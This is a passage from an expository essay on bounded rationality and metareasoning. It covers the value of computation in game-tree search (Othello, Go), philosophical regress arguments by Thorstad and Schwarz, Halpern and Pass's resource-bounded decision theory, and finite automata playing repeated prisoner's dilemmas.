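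This does not contradict the theorem, because the extra instruction is not in the language for which Russell and Subramanian proved it. But the choice of language can therefore matter as much as the optimisation. They acknowledged that they had studied only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve in a larger class.

The proof also depends on letters being independent, meaning that time spent on one letter does not reduce the time for the next and a mistake does not affect later letters. On Dean and Boddy's conveyor belt, several objects may be waiting at once, and thinking about one leaves less time for the others. They proposed giving each small slice of time to the object whose expected result was improving fastest. This is close to optimal when returns diminish and the slices are short enough, but it assumes that choosing the next object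 takes negligible time.

Russell and Subramanian suggested studying search algorithms next. A search program can use its results so far to decide which possibility to examine next or whether to stop, whereas the mail sorter runs its procedures in a fixed order regardless of their results.

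## A game-playing program that decides how long to search

Unlike the mail sorter, a game-playing program can choose each step of its search based on the results so far. A designer can therefore aim for the best computations for one particular decision, a goal between the best solution and the best program. This is Good's type II rationality, and chess was one of his examples.

A chess program chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. It expands a node by generating the positions one move further on. It scores these positions with a rough formula, called an evaluation function, and passes the scores back up the tree, assuming that each player picks their best move. Russell and Subramanian describe Good's ideal as a pair of machines, one that expands nodes and one that decides which nodes to expand. If each move has a time limit, the second machine picks, from all the sequences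 of expansions that finish in time, one that leads to the best move.

They add that a perfectly rational player would usually choose the same move, but that this agreement is in a sense accidental, because further expansions might have changed the program's choice. With hindsight, the ideal sequence of computations could be a single expansion that happened to favour the right move. No program can identify such a sequence before running it, so a usable rule has to rank computations by their expected results.

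### The value of a computation

In 1966, R. A. Howard showed how to calculate what it is worth to learn a fact before making a decision. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the use of this idea for computations to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and Good proposed it independently. Russell and Eric Wefald built it into game-playing programs in the late 1980s. The value of a computation $c$ is

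$$VOC(c) = E\left[\max_i \mu_i'\right] - \max_i \mu_i - cost(c)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the program's current rating of move $i$, $\mu_i'$ is its rating after the computation, and $E$ is the average over the possible results.

Suppose a program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.55, where a rating is an estimated chance of winning. A computation that searches further into B would change its rating to 0.75 or 0.35 with equal chance. These average 0.55, because otherwise B's current rating should already have been different. The program then plays B if B's rating rises and A if it falls. The expected rating of the chosen move is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675, which is 0.075 more than the program gets by playing A immediately. The computation is therefore worth running if the time it takes lowers the chance of winning by 0.05, for a net gain of 0.025, but not if the reduction is 0.10.

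The program gains only when the computation changes its choice. If the computation could only revise B to 0.58 or 0.52, the program would know more about B but play A either way, so the computation would not be worth even a little time. Looking further into the leading move can also help. If a computation would revise A to 0.70 or 0.50, the program would switch to B in the second case, and the expected rating would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.625.

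A program that follows this approach keeps running the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value. Then it plays the move with the highest rating.

### Looking one step ahead

The value of a computation also depends on the computations that might follow it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald kept the calculation manageable by evaluating each computation as if it were the last before the move. They called this the single-step assumption, and a rule based on it is now usually called myopic.

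An invented example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose A has a reliable rating of 0.60 and B is a sacrifice to which the opponent has two sensible replies. The program estimates a 0.5 chance of finding an answer to each reply, independently of the other. B wins and is worth 1 if the program can answer both replies, and otherwise loses and is worth 0, so its current rating is 0.25. Each computation determines whether the program has an answer to one reply. Even if the first computation finds an answer, B's rating rises only to 0.50, which is still below A's. No single computation can change the choice, so a program using the myopic rule plays A at once, however little time the computations take.

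A program that planned further ahead would check one reply and, if the result was good, check the other. It would find a win a quarter of the time, which would raise the expected value of its choice from 0.60 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. This takes 1.5 computations on average, and each one subtracts 0.02, so the net gain is 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07.

Russell and Wefald themselves showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Hay and colleagues later proved that the myopic rule, which relies on this assumption, can stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. If a computation is worth running under the myopic rule, the best policy would also continue, because it could at least run that computation and then move.

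### Results in Othello

Russell and Wefald tested the program MGSS\* on Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Its opponent used the standard method, alpha-beta search, which looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Both programs had the same evaluation function. MGSS\* won clearly and expanded significantly fewer nodes, despite relying on the single-step assumption.

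MGSS\* treated the expansion of a node as one indivisible computation, so it had to score every reply in a position or none. A revised program, MGSS2, scores one reply at a time. It comes from Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a reissue of a paper from 1990. To decide whether another reply is worth scoring, MGSS2 has to estimate the value of a position that it has only partly examined. If each of $n$ unexamined replies has probability $Q(x)$ of scoring $x$ or less, the probability that the lowest of them does so is

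$$1 - (1 - Q(x))^n$$

If each of ten replies has a 10% chance of being very damaging, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is. MGSS2 therefore rates a position below the worst reply it has found so far, by an amount that depends on how many replies remain. It also skips any position if no change in its score could affect which move looks best.

Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta searches of two depths. The games began from randomly generated positions, and the programs took turns playing black. He adjusted MGSS2's penalty for using time until the program played at least as well as its opponent.

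| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, MGSS2 to alpha-beta | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 to 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 to 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 used about a fifth as many nodes as the shallow search and about a sixtieth as many as the deep one. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, since a player equal to its opponent would win at least six of them by luck about 14% of the time. The reduction in nodes is much harder to attribute to luck. But counting nodes leaves out the time MGSS2 spent deciding which replies to score, and that time is hard to account for under the metalevel standard.

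The comparison with alpha-beta also does not show how much of MGSS2's advantage comes from using the value of computation. *Best-First Minimax Search* describes a much simpler program that always expands the node that determines the current rating of the whole position. It needs only an evaluation function and spends about as much time per node as alpha-beta, yet it also beat alpha-beta at Othello at moderate depths. Some of MGSS2's advantage may therefore come from searching selectively instead of to a uniform depth.

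### Planning a whole series of computations

Hay and colleagues avoid the single-step assumption by treating the search itself as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. The state is the list of results so far. In each state, the program either pays $c$ to run another computation or stops and receives the rating of its best move. A policy $\pi$, which specifies what to do in each state, has the value

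$$V^{\pi} = E\left[\max_i \mu_i(S_N) - cN\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of computations the program runs before it stops, and $S_N$ is the state then. The best policy balances the time every possible continuation would take against the improvement it may bring, including cases like the sacrifice, where the first result matters only because of the second.

In this model, the best policy runs on average no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by $c$, the penalty for each computation. The value of perfect information is what the program would gain from learning exactly how every move would turn out. If that gain is 0.10 and $c$ is 0.001, the best policy runs at most 100 computations on average.

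No such limit applies to an individual decision, as Hay and colleagues show with a choice between two moves. One is known to succeed half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely at the start. The program can simulate the uncertain move repeatedly. With a suitable penalty per simulation, the best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are level, the two rates are again equally likely, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile, however many simulations the program has run. Two simulations after a tie lead to another tie with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, but the difference does not affect their argument). Very long searches are therefore possible but increasingly rare, and under the best policy the total penalty can occasionally exceed the value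 of the decision.

The best computation can also depend on options it does not examine, so no rule that scores each option separately can always choose correctly. In another of their examples, a risky option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a safer one is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chance. Examining either one lowers the final result by 0.2. The program also has a third option, whose value it knows. If that value is 0, the program should examine the risky option first, for an expected result of 1.05 rather than 1.01. If it is 1, the program should start with the safer option, for 1.20 rather than 1.14.

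Calculating the best policy for many moves at once usually takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues propose an approximation called the blinkered policy. It can plan any number of computations but assumes they will all concern the same move. In the sacrifice example, it would find the plan of checking both replies. It can still miss cases where the choice changes only if the estimate for one move falls and the estimate for another rises. Suppose move A is estimated at 0.60 and a computation could lower that to 0.55 or raise it to 0.65, while move B is estimated at 0.50 and a computation could lower that to 0.42 or raise it to 0.58. Neither computation can change the choice alone, but together they do so a quarter of the time.

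The blinkered policy had the lowest average loss of all the methods tested in simulated choices among 25 options, repeated 1,000 times at each of a wide range of penalties for computing. The loss counted both poor choices and the penalty for computing. The myopic rule did not improve much as the penalty fell, because it soon reached a state in which no single simulation could change its choice and stopped there.

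### Results in Go

Go programs of the period relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a move by playing out many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Most chose which move to simulate next using UCT, a method from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to win as much as possible while learning which machine is best. Each pull of a bad machine loses money, so the gambler has a reason to avoid machines that look poor.

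Hay and colleagues point out that this reason does not apply to simulations, because simulating a bad move takes no more computing time than simulating a good one. UCT therefore runs too few simulations of moves that currently look weak but might turn out to be best. Bandit methods also have no rule for when to stop, because the gambler goes on playing indefinitely.

To test an alternative, they modified Pachi, a strong Go program. Their version used an upper limit on the value of the information to choose which first move to simulate, and UCT for the rest of each simulated game. It stopped when no simulation was expected to bring enough improvement, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. This makes the downside of computing concrete, since each simulation run now leaves one fewer for later in the game.

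The two versions played on a small 9-by-9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified version won 64% of its games against the original. If the two were equally strong, chance would rarely move the result of 1,000 games more than three percentage points from 50%, so the advantage is real. Stopping early helped most with intermediate numbers of simulations. With very few, it led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little later in the game.

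The result supports the general approach more than the exact theory. Hay and colleagues chose the stopping threshold by trying several values in play, because they could not directly calculate the value of the time a simulation takes. They also had no better method than UCT for positions deeper in the tree, where a simulation helps only indirectly, by improving the rating of a first move. They changed both how simulations are chosen and when to stop, so the 64% reflects the combined effect of the two changes.

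### Learning which computations to run

A program can also learn through practice a policy for choosing computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets up such a problem for an agent that plans a path through a branching tree. Each place in the tree has a reward of 1 or −1, which are equally likely at first. The agent can reveal the reward at any place, with a fixed amount $\lambda$ deducted from its total reward each time, or stop and take the path that looks best.

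The smallest tree has a starting place and two branches. Revealing the reward at the start is worthless, because every path collects it. Revealing the reward on one branch is worth 0.5, since the agent takes that branch if the reward is 1 and otherwise takes the other, whose expected reward is 0. The agent should therefore reveal one branch's reward if $\lambda$ is less than 0.5. Revealing the second branch's reward as well never helps. If the first reward is 1, the agent cannot do better, and if it is −1, the agent takes the second branch whatever its reward. Larger trees have too many combinations of revealed and hidden rewards to work through by hand, which makes learning attractive.

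An agent that learns how to choose computations does most of that work during training, before it has to act. It still has to apply what it has learned, but this can be much quicker than solving the metalevel problem for each decision. Developers now also use this approach for language models that decide how long to reason.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

In the first example, the program gains 0.025 by running a computation, after subtracting 0.05 for the time it takes. But if working out that the computation is worth running takes away another 0.03, the program would have done better to play A immediately. It could first estimate whether working this out is worthwhile, but that estimate also takes time, and the program would then need to decide whether to make the estimate.

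In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes the same regress for a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is which amount to choose. Deliberation takes time and effort, so a fuller version of the problem adds the choice of how to deliberate. That choice also takes time and effort, so a still fuller version adds the choice of how to make it. Each version seems to improve on the previous one for the same reason, which leaves it unclear which problem the person actually faces, or whether any answer to it counts as rational.

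One reply is to accept the whole hierarchy of problems and look for its limit. In Thorstad's account, a model published by Barton Lipman in 1991 extends the series, typically beyond all the finite levels, to a final problem that includes every option for acting, deliberating and choosing how to deliberate. An agent is rational if it takes the best option in this final problem. If that option is to search for a hotel by a simple rule, for example, then following the rule is rational, and so is booking the hotel it finds. The model answers the worry that the regress leaves no complete problem to solve. Thorstad's main doubt is that people and machines with limited time do not face anything resembling an infinite hierarchy of problems. The model can describe what an ideal theorist would call rational for a limited agent, but does not give the agent a way to save time.

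Another reply is to stop deliberating at some level and satisfice. Thorstad attributes this to the social theorist Jon Elster, but doesn't see how it helps. A satisficer needs an aspiration level and an order in which to examine options, and people often deliberate about both.

Engineers usually choose a simple metalevel rule that takes little computation to run. Russell calculated some of MGSS2's probability distributions in advance and stored them in tables. MGSS2 approximated the value of a computation where the exact value would have needed unrealistically large tables. Hay and colleagues calculate how much work metareasoning takes when a program compares one uncertain move with an alternative of known value. The program can find the best policy in a number of steps proportional to $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the utility lost by running one simulation. Halving $c$ therefore quadruples the work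 of planning how many simulations to run. Hay and colleagues recommend such planning when $c$ is large or the decision is critical, since otherwise the planning may use more computation than it saves.

Such shortcuts are reasonable, but the metalevel standard cannot justify them. Russell and Subramanian argue that a type II agent cannot justify a suboptimal series of computations if it considers only the current decision. The justification has to come from the design of a program that will make many decisions. MGSS2 does not need to establish that its approximations are worth using during a game, because they are already part of its code.

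This ends the regress for the program, though the designer still has to decide how long to look for a better one. That search can take a great deal of effort, but the designer does it only once. Effort worth 1,000 points would never be worthwhile for a single move, but if it improves the program by 0.01 points per move, the gains equal the effort after 100,000 moves.

### Whether a poor move can be rational

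Suppose the best program for a given machine uses the myopic rule, because a rule that looked further ahead would be too slow on most positions. In the sacrifice example, it plays A without checking B. If B would have won and A only draws, the move is a mistake even though the program is the best available. Thorstad calls the general form of this puzzle the problem of rational irrationality.

The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, holding that when deliberation is not worth the effort, it is rational to be irrational. Most later writers on bounded rationality have preferred Simon's idea of procedural rationality, according to which move A is rational because a good procedure produced it. Thorstad calls this "the way of indirection" because it evaluates an action only through the process behind it.

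Thorstad objects to the view that a good policy makes everything that follows from it rational, because it hides distinctions that people want to make. His example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost \$1.10 and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. There is good evidence that they know they might be wrong, yet they let the quick answer stand. This may be a sensible policy, because checking every quick answer would take a lot of effort. Thorstad wants to say that these people managed their thinking well but reasoned badly and reached a bad answer. The view he opposes rules this out, because if their policy was good, it counts their reasoning and their answer as rational too.

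Another approach lowers the standard for actions, so that an action is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad associates this with the philosopher Michael Slote. Slote imagined a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk, and held that her choice was acceptable. Thorstad replies that she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. He also notes that people who learn that they have booked the wrong hotel or borrowed too much usually want to change their decision rather than defend it as good enough.

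Thorstad's own answer is to evaluate each level separately and require the best at each. An action is rational if no other action has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way of deliberating does. The two verdicts can differ because the time and effort spent deliberating affect the value of a procedure but not the value of a hotel room. In the chess case, the program is right even though its move is wrong. Thorstad says that Knight's paradox disappears because nothing is both rational and irrational at the same level.

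He adds that the verdict on the process often deserves at least as much consideration. His example is a mother who takes out a loan she cannot repay because urgent problems at work and at home occupy all her attention, and whose family is then evicted. He thinks that taking the loan was irrational and that her family can blame her for it, but that she allocated her attention rationally. Someone who believes that society owes help only to people who are not at fault would have to decide whether to judge her by the loan or by how she allocated her attention. If the latter, the family should get a home.

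Thorstad's view works well for evaluating programs. An engineer can record A as a mistake without concluding that the program needs to change, just as the navigation device's worst routes are no reason to replace the quick program. But separating the levels doesn't settle which probabilities determine the expected utility of a chess move. The program rates A at 0.60 and B at 0.25, so A is the rational move by its own ratings. But chess has no hidden information, and the rules alone imply that B wins, so A is irrational if the move is judged by everything that follows from what the program has stored.

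### An argument that calculating is never worthwhile

A similar difficulty appears in an argument by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz that a rational agent should never calculate expected utilities if calculating itself lowers utility. In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz imagines an agent that can go left, go right, or calculate which of these has the higher expected utility and then do that. Calculating must end in going left or going right, and the agent could have done either without the loss of utility from calculating.

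Suppose the cost is a fixed amount $k$, and let $p$ be the probability that the calculation recommends going left. Schwarz assumes that the recommendation is independent of the state of the world, because it depends only on probabilities and utilities that the agent already has. The expected utility of calculating is then

$$EU(\text{Calculate}) = p \, EU(\text{Left}) + (1-p)\, EU(\text{Right}) - k$$

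The value of calculating is a weighted average of the values of the two direct options, minus the penalty $k$, so it is always lower than the value of the better option. If left is worth 0.60, right is worth 0.55, $k$ is 0.05 and $p$ is one half, calculating is worth 0.525.

With the same ratings and the same penalty for computing, the first chess example gave 0.675 − 0.05 = 0.625. The difference comes from the independence assumption. The chess program plays B only if the computation raises B's rating to 0.75, so it tends to choose B when B is good. The value of computation treats a calculation like an observation, whose result is evidence about how the game will go. Schwarz's agent learns nothing about the world by calculating, so its choice is no more likely to be right afterwards.

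One of the two ways out that Schwarz considers is to treat calculating as a process for choosing an action and to compare it only with other processes, such as trusting one's instincts, so that calculation is sometimes worthwhile. But this seems to imply that an agent cannot go left without first choosing a process, which would require another process. If the regress can stop at some level, he asks, why can't it stop one level earlier, with the agent simply going left? At a fork in the road, going left, going right and sitting down to calculate all seem to be real options. He is not convinced by this way out, though he allows that someone might rescue it. Russell and Subramanian's approach avoids the question because the designer chooses the process and the agent only runs it.

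The other solution concerns what the agent already knows. In standard Bayesian theory, an agent assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it is certain of. If it is certain of its own probabilities and utilities, it already knows what the calculation would recommend, so doing the calculation would be a waste. An agent that has something to learn by calculating must therefore fall short of this ideal, perhaps because its probabilities are inconsistent. Schwarz points out that it is then unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right standard for the agent. He concludes that we need a good model of bounded agents to determine when they should calculate.

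He was not sure that existing models provided one. In work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others, an agent chooses an algorithm before it makes an ordinary choice, and a full calculation can easily be worthwhile in some cases and not in others. Schwarz saw this as a version of the reply about processes. He thought the harder problem, which these models mention only briefly, was that an agent unsure of an algorithm's output has to give some probability to logically impossible states of affairs.

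## A bet on prime numbers and a repeated game, with computation charged for

The models that Schwarz had in mind treat the choice of an algorithm as a decision. Halpern and Pass (2011) introduce their model with a bet in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*. An agent sees a whole number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer wins \$1,000, a wrong one loses \$1,000, and passing earns \$1. Under the classical theory of choice, which assigns no penalty to computation, the agent should give the right answer every time, because whether a number is prime follows from arithmetic. But someone without a computer would probably pass on all but the easiest numbers.

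In Halpern and Pass's framework, the agent chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine gives the answer. The expected utility of machine $M$ is

$$EU(M) = \sum_{s,\,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\, t,\, \mathcal{O}(M,s,t),\, \mathcal{C}(M,s,t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the machine's input, which in the bet is the number, and $s$ is the state of the world. $\Pr(s,t)$ is the probability of $s$ and $t$ occurring together, $\mathcal{O}(M,s,t)$ is the machine's output and $\mathcal{C}(M,s,t)$ is its complexity. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or how hard the program is to think of. The utility $u$ depends on both output and complexity, so any of these can lower it. Russell and Subramanian's formula has no separate term for complexity.

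### The best program for the bet

Halpern and Pass give no accuracy or cost figures for the bet, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a quick test costs nothing and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the number is prime. It earns 0.9 × \$1,000 − 0.1 × \$1,000 = \$800 on average. An exact test always wins the \$1,000, so it is better if it costs less than \$200. If it costs more, the agent should use the quick test, even though it is wrong 10% of the time.

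The agent may not need either test if it knows how the numbers are chosen. About 3.7% of the whole numbers below $2^{40}$ (roughly 1.1 trillion) are prime. If each is equally likely, a program that always answers "not prime" earns about \$925.

| Program | Average if 3.7% of numbers are prime | Average if half are prime |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | \$1 | \$1 |
| Always answer "not prime" | \$925 | \$0 |
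| Quick test | \$800 | \$800 |
| Exact test costing $c$ | \$1,000 − $c$ | \$1,000 − $c$ |

On uniform draws, the exact test is worth running only if it costs less than about \$75. The quick test is free but still not worth running. When it indicates a prime, the number is not prime about 74% of the time, so the agent should answer "not prime" whatever the result. If half the numbers are prime, the quick test earns \$799 more than passing, the best option without a test.

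Halpern and Pass make a similar point about the value of learning a good method. They give 10 points for a right answer and 1 for passing, and a program that runs for more than $2^{20}$ steps loses 10 points. Suppose the agent knows that some program answers correctly within that limit for every number, but not which program. If primes and other numbers are equally likely, learning which one could be worth close to 9 points, because the agent could otherwise do little better than pass. If the number is instead drawn uniformly, learning this is worth much less, because always answering "not prime" already earns close to 10.

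### One known number

These comparisons assume that the agent chooses its program before it sees the number. If it chooses afterwards, as Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, the best machine for that number just prints the correct answer and stops. The answer is "prime" for 2,147,483,647 and "not prime" for 4,294,967,297, which equals 641 × 6,700,417. Either machine wins \$1,000 at almost no cost, and a machine that tests the number can do no better.

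With only one possible task, a program's average score is its score on that task, so the best program is one that just prints the best answer. Optimising the program is then the same as optimising the solution. But whoever picks between the two machines has to know whether the number is prime, and the framework does not count the computation needed to find that out.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives an example in which the best program overall does not give the best answer for each input. An agent sees a random odd number between $2^{100}$ and $2^{101}$ and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1,000 and passing earns 1. Testing the number takes enough computation to lose 2 points, so a right answer found this way scores 0. Always answering "not prime" would lose about 27 points on average, since nearly 3% of odd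 numbers of this size are prime. The best single program therefore passes every time. But for any given number, some program earns 2 points by printing the right answer without testing.

In ordinary game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each input that can occur. If it were not best for some input, the player could improve it by changing the response to that input alone. This argument fails when the machine is penalised for computation, because it has to recognise an input before it can respond differently to it, and that takes time too.

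A similar collapse can happen with many possible numbers. Storing one bit for each number below $2^{40}$ takes about 137 gigabytes, so a program could store all the answers and look up the one it needs. If the agent is penalised only for running time, and looking up an answer is quick enough, this table may be the best program whatever the task distribution. It loses that advantage once the agent is also penalised for the length of the program or for the work of filling in the table. The framework allows such penalties, but someone has to decide which to include.

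### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

An agent can see a number without knowing whether it is prime. Halpern and colleagues represent this uncertainty with the state of the world, $s$, so that the number is prime in some states and not in others. Suppose the agent assigns a total probability of 30% to the states where it is prime. Printing "prime" then has an expected value of −\$400, and printing "not prime" has an expected value of \$400. An exact test is worth \$1,000 minus its cost, so the agent should run it if it costs less than \$600. In that case, the best program again does some computing, even though there is only one number. For an observer who knows the answer, the best machine is still the one that simply prints it.

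If the number is prime, the states in which it is not prime are mathematically impossible. Philosophers call such states "impossible possible worlds". Halpern and Pass include them because without them the agent would be certain of the answer. They also need impossible states to describe the machines, because how long a program runs on a given input and what it prints are mathematical facts too, and the agent may be wrong about both.

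This step troubled Schwarz. Halpern and colleagues' states make the agent's decision well defined, but the framework does not determine how likely each impossible state should be. An agent that finds that 2,147,483,647 is not divisible by 3 should presumably become more confident that it is prime. Standard probability theory cannot be used to work out how much, because it gives every mathematical truth probability 1.

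Halpern and Pass acknowledge a related gap. They assume the agent can assign a probability to an event such as a program stopping within 10,000 steps, but working out that probability is itself a computation. In their game-theoretic work, they assume players know the resources every machine uses. Players search for the best machine before scoring begins, as Russell and Subramanian's designer does, and are not charged for the search. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with enough experience or theoretical knowledge to understand how the machines behave.

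### What half a combination is worth

An agent that is charged for computation can benefit from information that reveals nothing about the question it wants to answer. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth \$1,000,000 to the agent and is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, since each of the 1,000 numbers is as likely as before. A standard calculation based on those probabilities therefore assigns the digits no value.

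Suppose the agent has time to try $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. There are $2^{40}$ in total, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. Once it knows 20 digits, only $2^{20}$ combinations remain, and it has time to try them all. The digits are therefore worth almost the full \$1,000,000. A computer $2^{20}$ times faster would be worth the same, because it could try all $2^{40}$ combinations in the time available.

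Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information as

$$E\left[\sup_{M} E_q[u_M]\right] - \sup_{M} E[u_M]$$

Here $q$ is what the agent learns, $E_q$ is the average given that information, and $u_M$ is the utility of running machine $M$, including the charge for computing. "Sup" stands for the highest value that the machines reach or approach. Halpern and Pass use it because there may be infinitely many machines and no single best one. This formula gives the value of learning something that makes the whole search easier, whereas the value of computation applies to a single step.

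The formula lets the agent choose its machine after it learns $q$, and this timing can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent earns \$100 for guessing a random number from 1 to 100. Without help, it can expect to earn \$1. If an informant will answer seven yes-or-no questions, the agent can find the number by halving the range with each question, so the conversation is worth \$99.

Halpern and Pass then consider an informant that sends the product of two large primes and reveals the secret number only if the agent finds those primes. If there were no charge for computation, this conversation would also be worth \$99. But factoring a large number probably takes so much computation that the charge leaves the conversation worth almost nothing. This conclusion assumes that the agent must choose its program before the conversation starts. An agent that could choose afterwards, with no uncertainty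 about mathematics, would pick a program that just prints the two primes.

### A game of one hundred rounds

In a game, unlike in the bet on prime numbers, an opponent may change its program in response to the agent's choice of program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Defecting therefore earns a player 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

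Suppose the players repeat this game 100 times and know how many rounds there are. If they always cooperated, each would earn 300 points. But in the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In every Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game, the players defect throughout and get −300 points each. In experiments, people often cooperate and do much better.

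The argument assumes that players can use any strategy, however complicated. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that the number of possible strategies in this game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

### A limit on memory

Neyman restricts the players to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects needs 100, because it has to count the rounds.

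*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a 1985 result by Neyman that cooperation becomes an equilibrium if each player can have at least 2 states but fewer than 100. Suppose both players use tit for tat and earn 300 points each. One of them could earn 302 by defecting only in the last round, but a machine with 99 states cannot count that far. If it ever defects against an opponent that keeps cooperating, it must first do so by round 99. The opponent then defects in round 100, and the total is at most 296. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the limit does not guarantee cooperation.

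Neyman also showed that players can sustain cooperation with machines large enough to count the rounds. Let $T$ be the number of rounds and $k$ any positive whole number. If the game is long enough and both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within $1/k$ of the payoff from full cooperation. With a million rounds and $k = 3$, this range runs from 100 states to $10^{18}$. The theorem doesn't specify how long the game must be, so a million rounds may not be enough.

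Halpern and Pass explain that, in these equilibria, the players make random moves for a short period and then have to remember them. Remembering the moves takes many states, which leaves fewer for counting rounds. Halpern and Pass doubt that strategies this complicated can explain why people cooperate. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and needs an upper limit on only one of the automata.

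Cooperation disappears again when the players have enough memory. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that if both players have at least $2^{n-1}$ states in a game of $n$ rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, the threshold is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ states.

For one agent with a fixed task distribution, extra memory cannot lower the best possible score, because any program that fits in a small memory also fits in a larger one. But in the repeated game, extra memory can make both players worse off. They can sustain cooperation and earn 300 points with 99 states each, whereas every equilibrium gives them −300 when they have $10^{30}$ states each.

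### A price on memory

Players can also have as much memory as they like but lose points for what they use. Halpern and Pass trace this approach to a 1986 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which players care about both their winnings and the number of states in their automata. In the 100-round game, defecting only in the last round earns 2 extra points but takes 98 more states than tit for tat. Counting the rounds is therefore not worthwhile if the deduction for each state is more than about 0.02 points.

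In Halpern and Pass's own model, a player whose machine uses any memory loses at least a fixed amount $\alpha$ of payoff. Later payoffs are also discounted, with the payoff in round $m$ multiplied by $\delta^m$, where $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1. In a game of $N$ rounds, a player gains $2\delta^N$ by defecting only in the last round. Halpern and Pass prove that both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium if $N$ is greater than 2 and $\alpha \ge 2\delta^N$.

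If $\delta$ is 0.9, for example, the gain is about 0.7 points in a 10-round game, 0.01 in a 50-round game and 0.00005 in a 100-round game. A charge of 0.1 points deters a player from counting 50 rounds, but not 10.

The proof also has to rule out machines that use no memory but defect at random. Such a machine cannot recognise the last round, so it is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in the last round. When $\delta$ is above 0.5, an early defection loses more than a last-round defection gains.

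The result depends on how Halpern and Pass measure memory. Their machines receive the opponent's previous move as an input, so tit for tat only has to copy it and loses no points for memory. As an automaton, tit for tat has one state for cooperating and another for defecting, but two tit-for-tat machines playing each other never enter the second state. If points are deducted for each state, either player could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates, earn the same 300 points from the game and avoid the deduction for the second state. Two tit-for-tat machines are therefore not an equilibrium, however small the deduction. Once one player always cooperates, the other does best by always defecting.

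A machine that uses all its states in normal play avoids this problem. One such machine has two states. It defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects, at which point it returns to the first state. Two of these machines defect in round 1 and cooperate for the other 99 rounds, earning 294 points each. A one-state machine scores lower against this opponent, earning 100 points if it always defects and losing 500 if it always cooperates. Defecting in round 100 as well would earn 2 more points but require 97 more states. The two machines are therefore in equilibrium if the charge for each state is between about 0.02 and 194 points.

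In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) found that the possible equilibria of infinitely repeated games are strongly restricted when players care about the number of states in their automata. This result applies when players care first about their winnings and use the number of states only to break ties. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that the full range of equilibrium payoffs returns if using memory reduces a player's payoff and players can choose their automata at random.

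A simulation of evolving automata suggests that it also matters which aspect of computation is penalised. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a population that mostly defected at first came to cooperate in a game with a fixed number of rounds. Cooperation broke down under a penalty on machine size, but not under a penalty on frequent state switching. One possible reason is that a size penalty applies even to states that a machine needs only for punishing defectors. Two cooperating tit-for-tat machines never switch states, so they incur no switching penalty.

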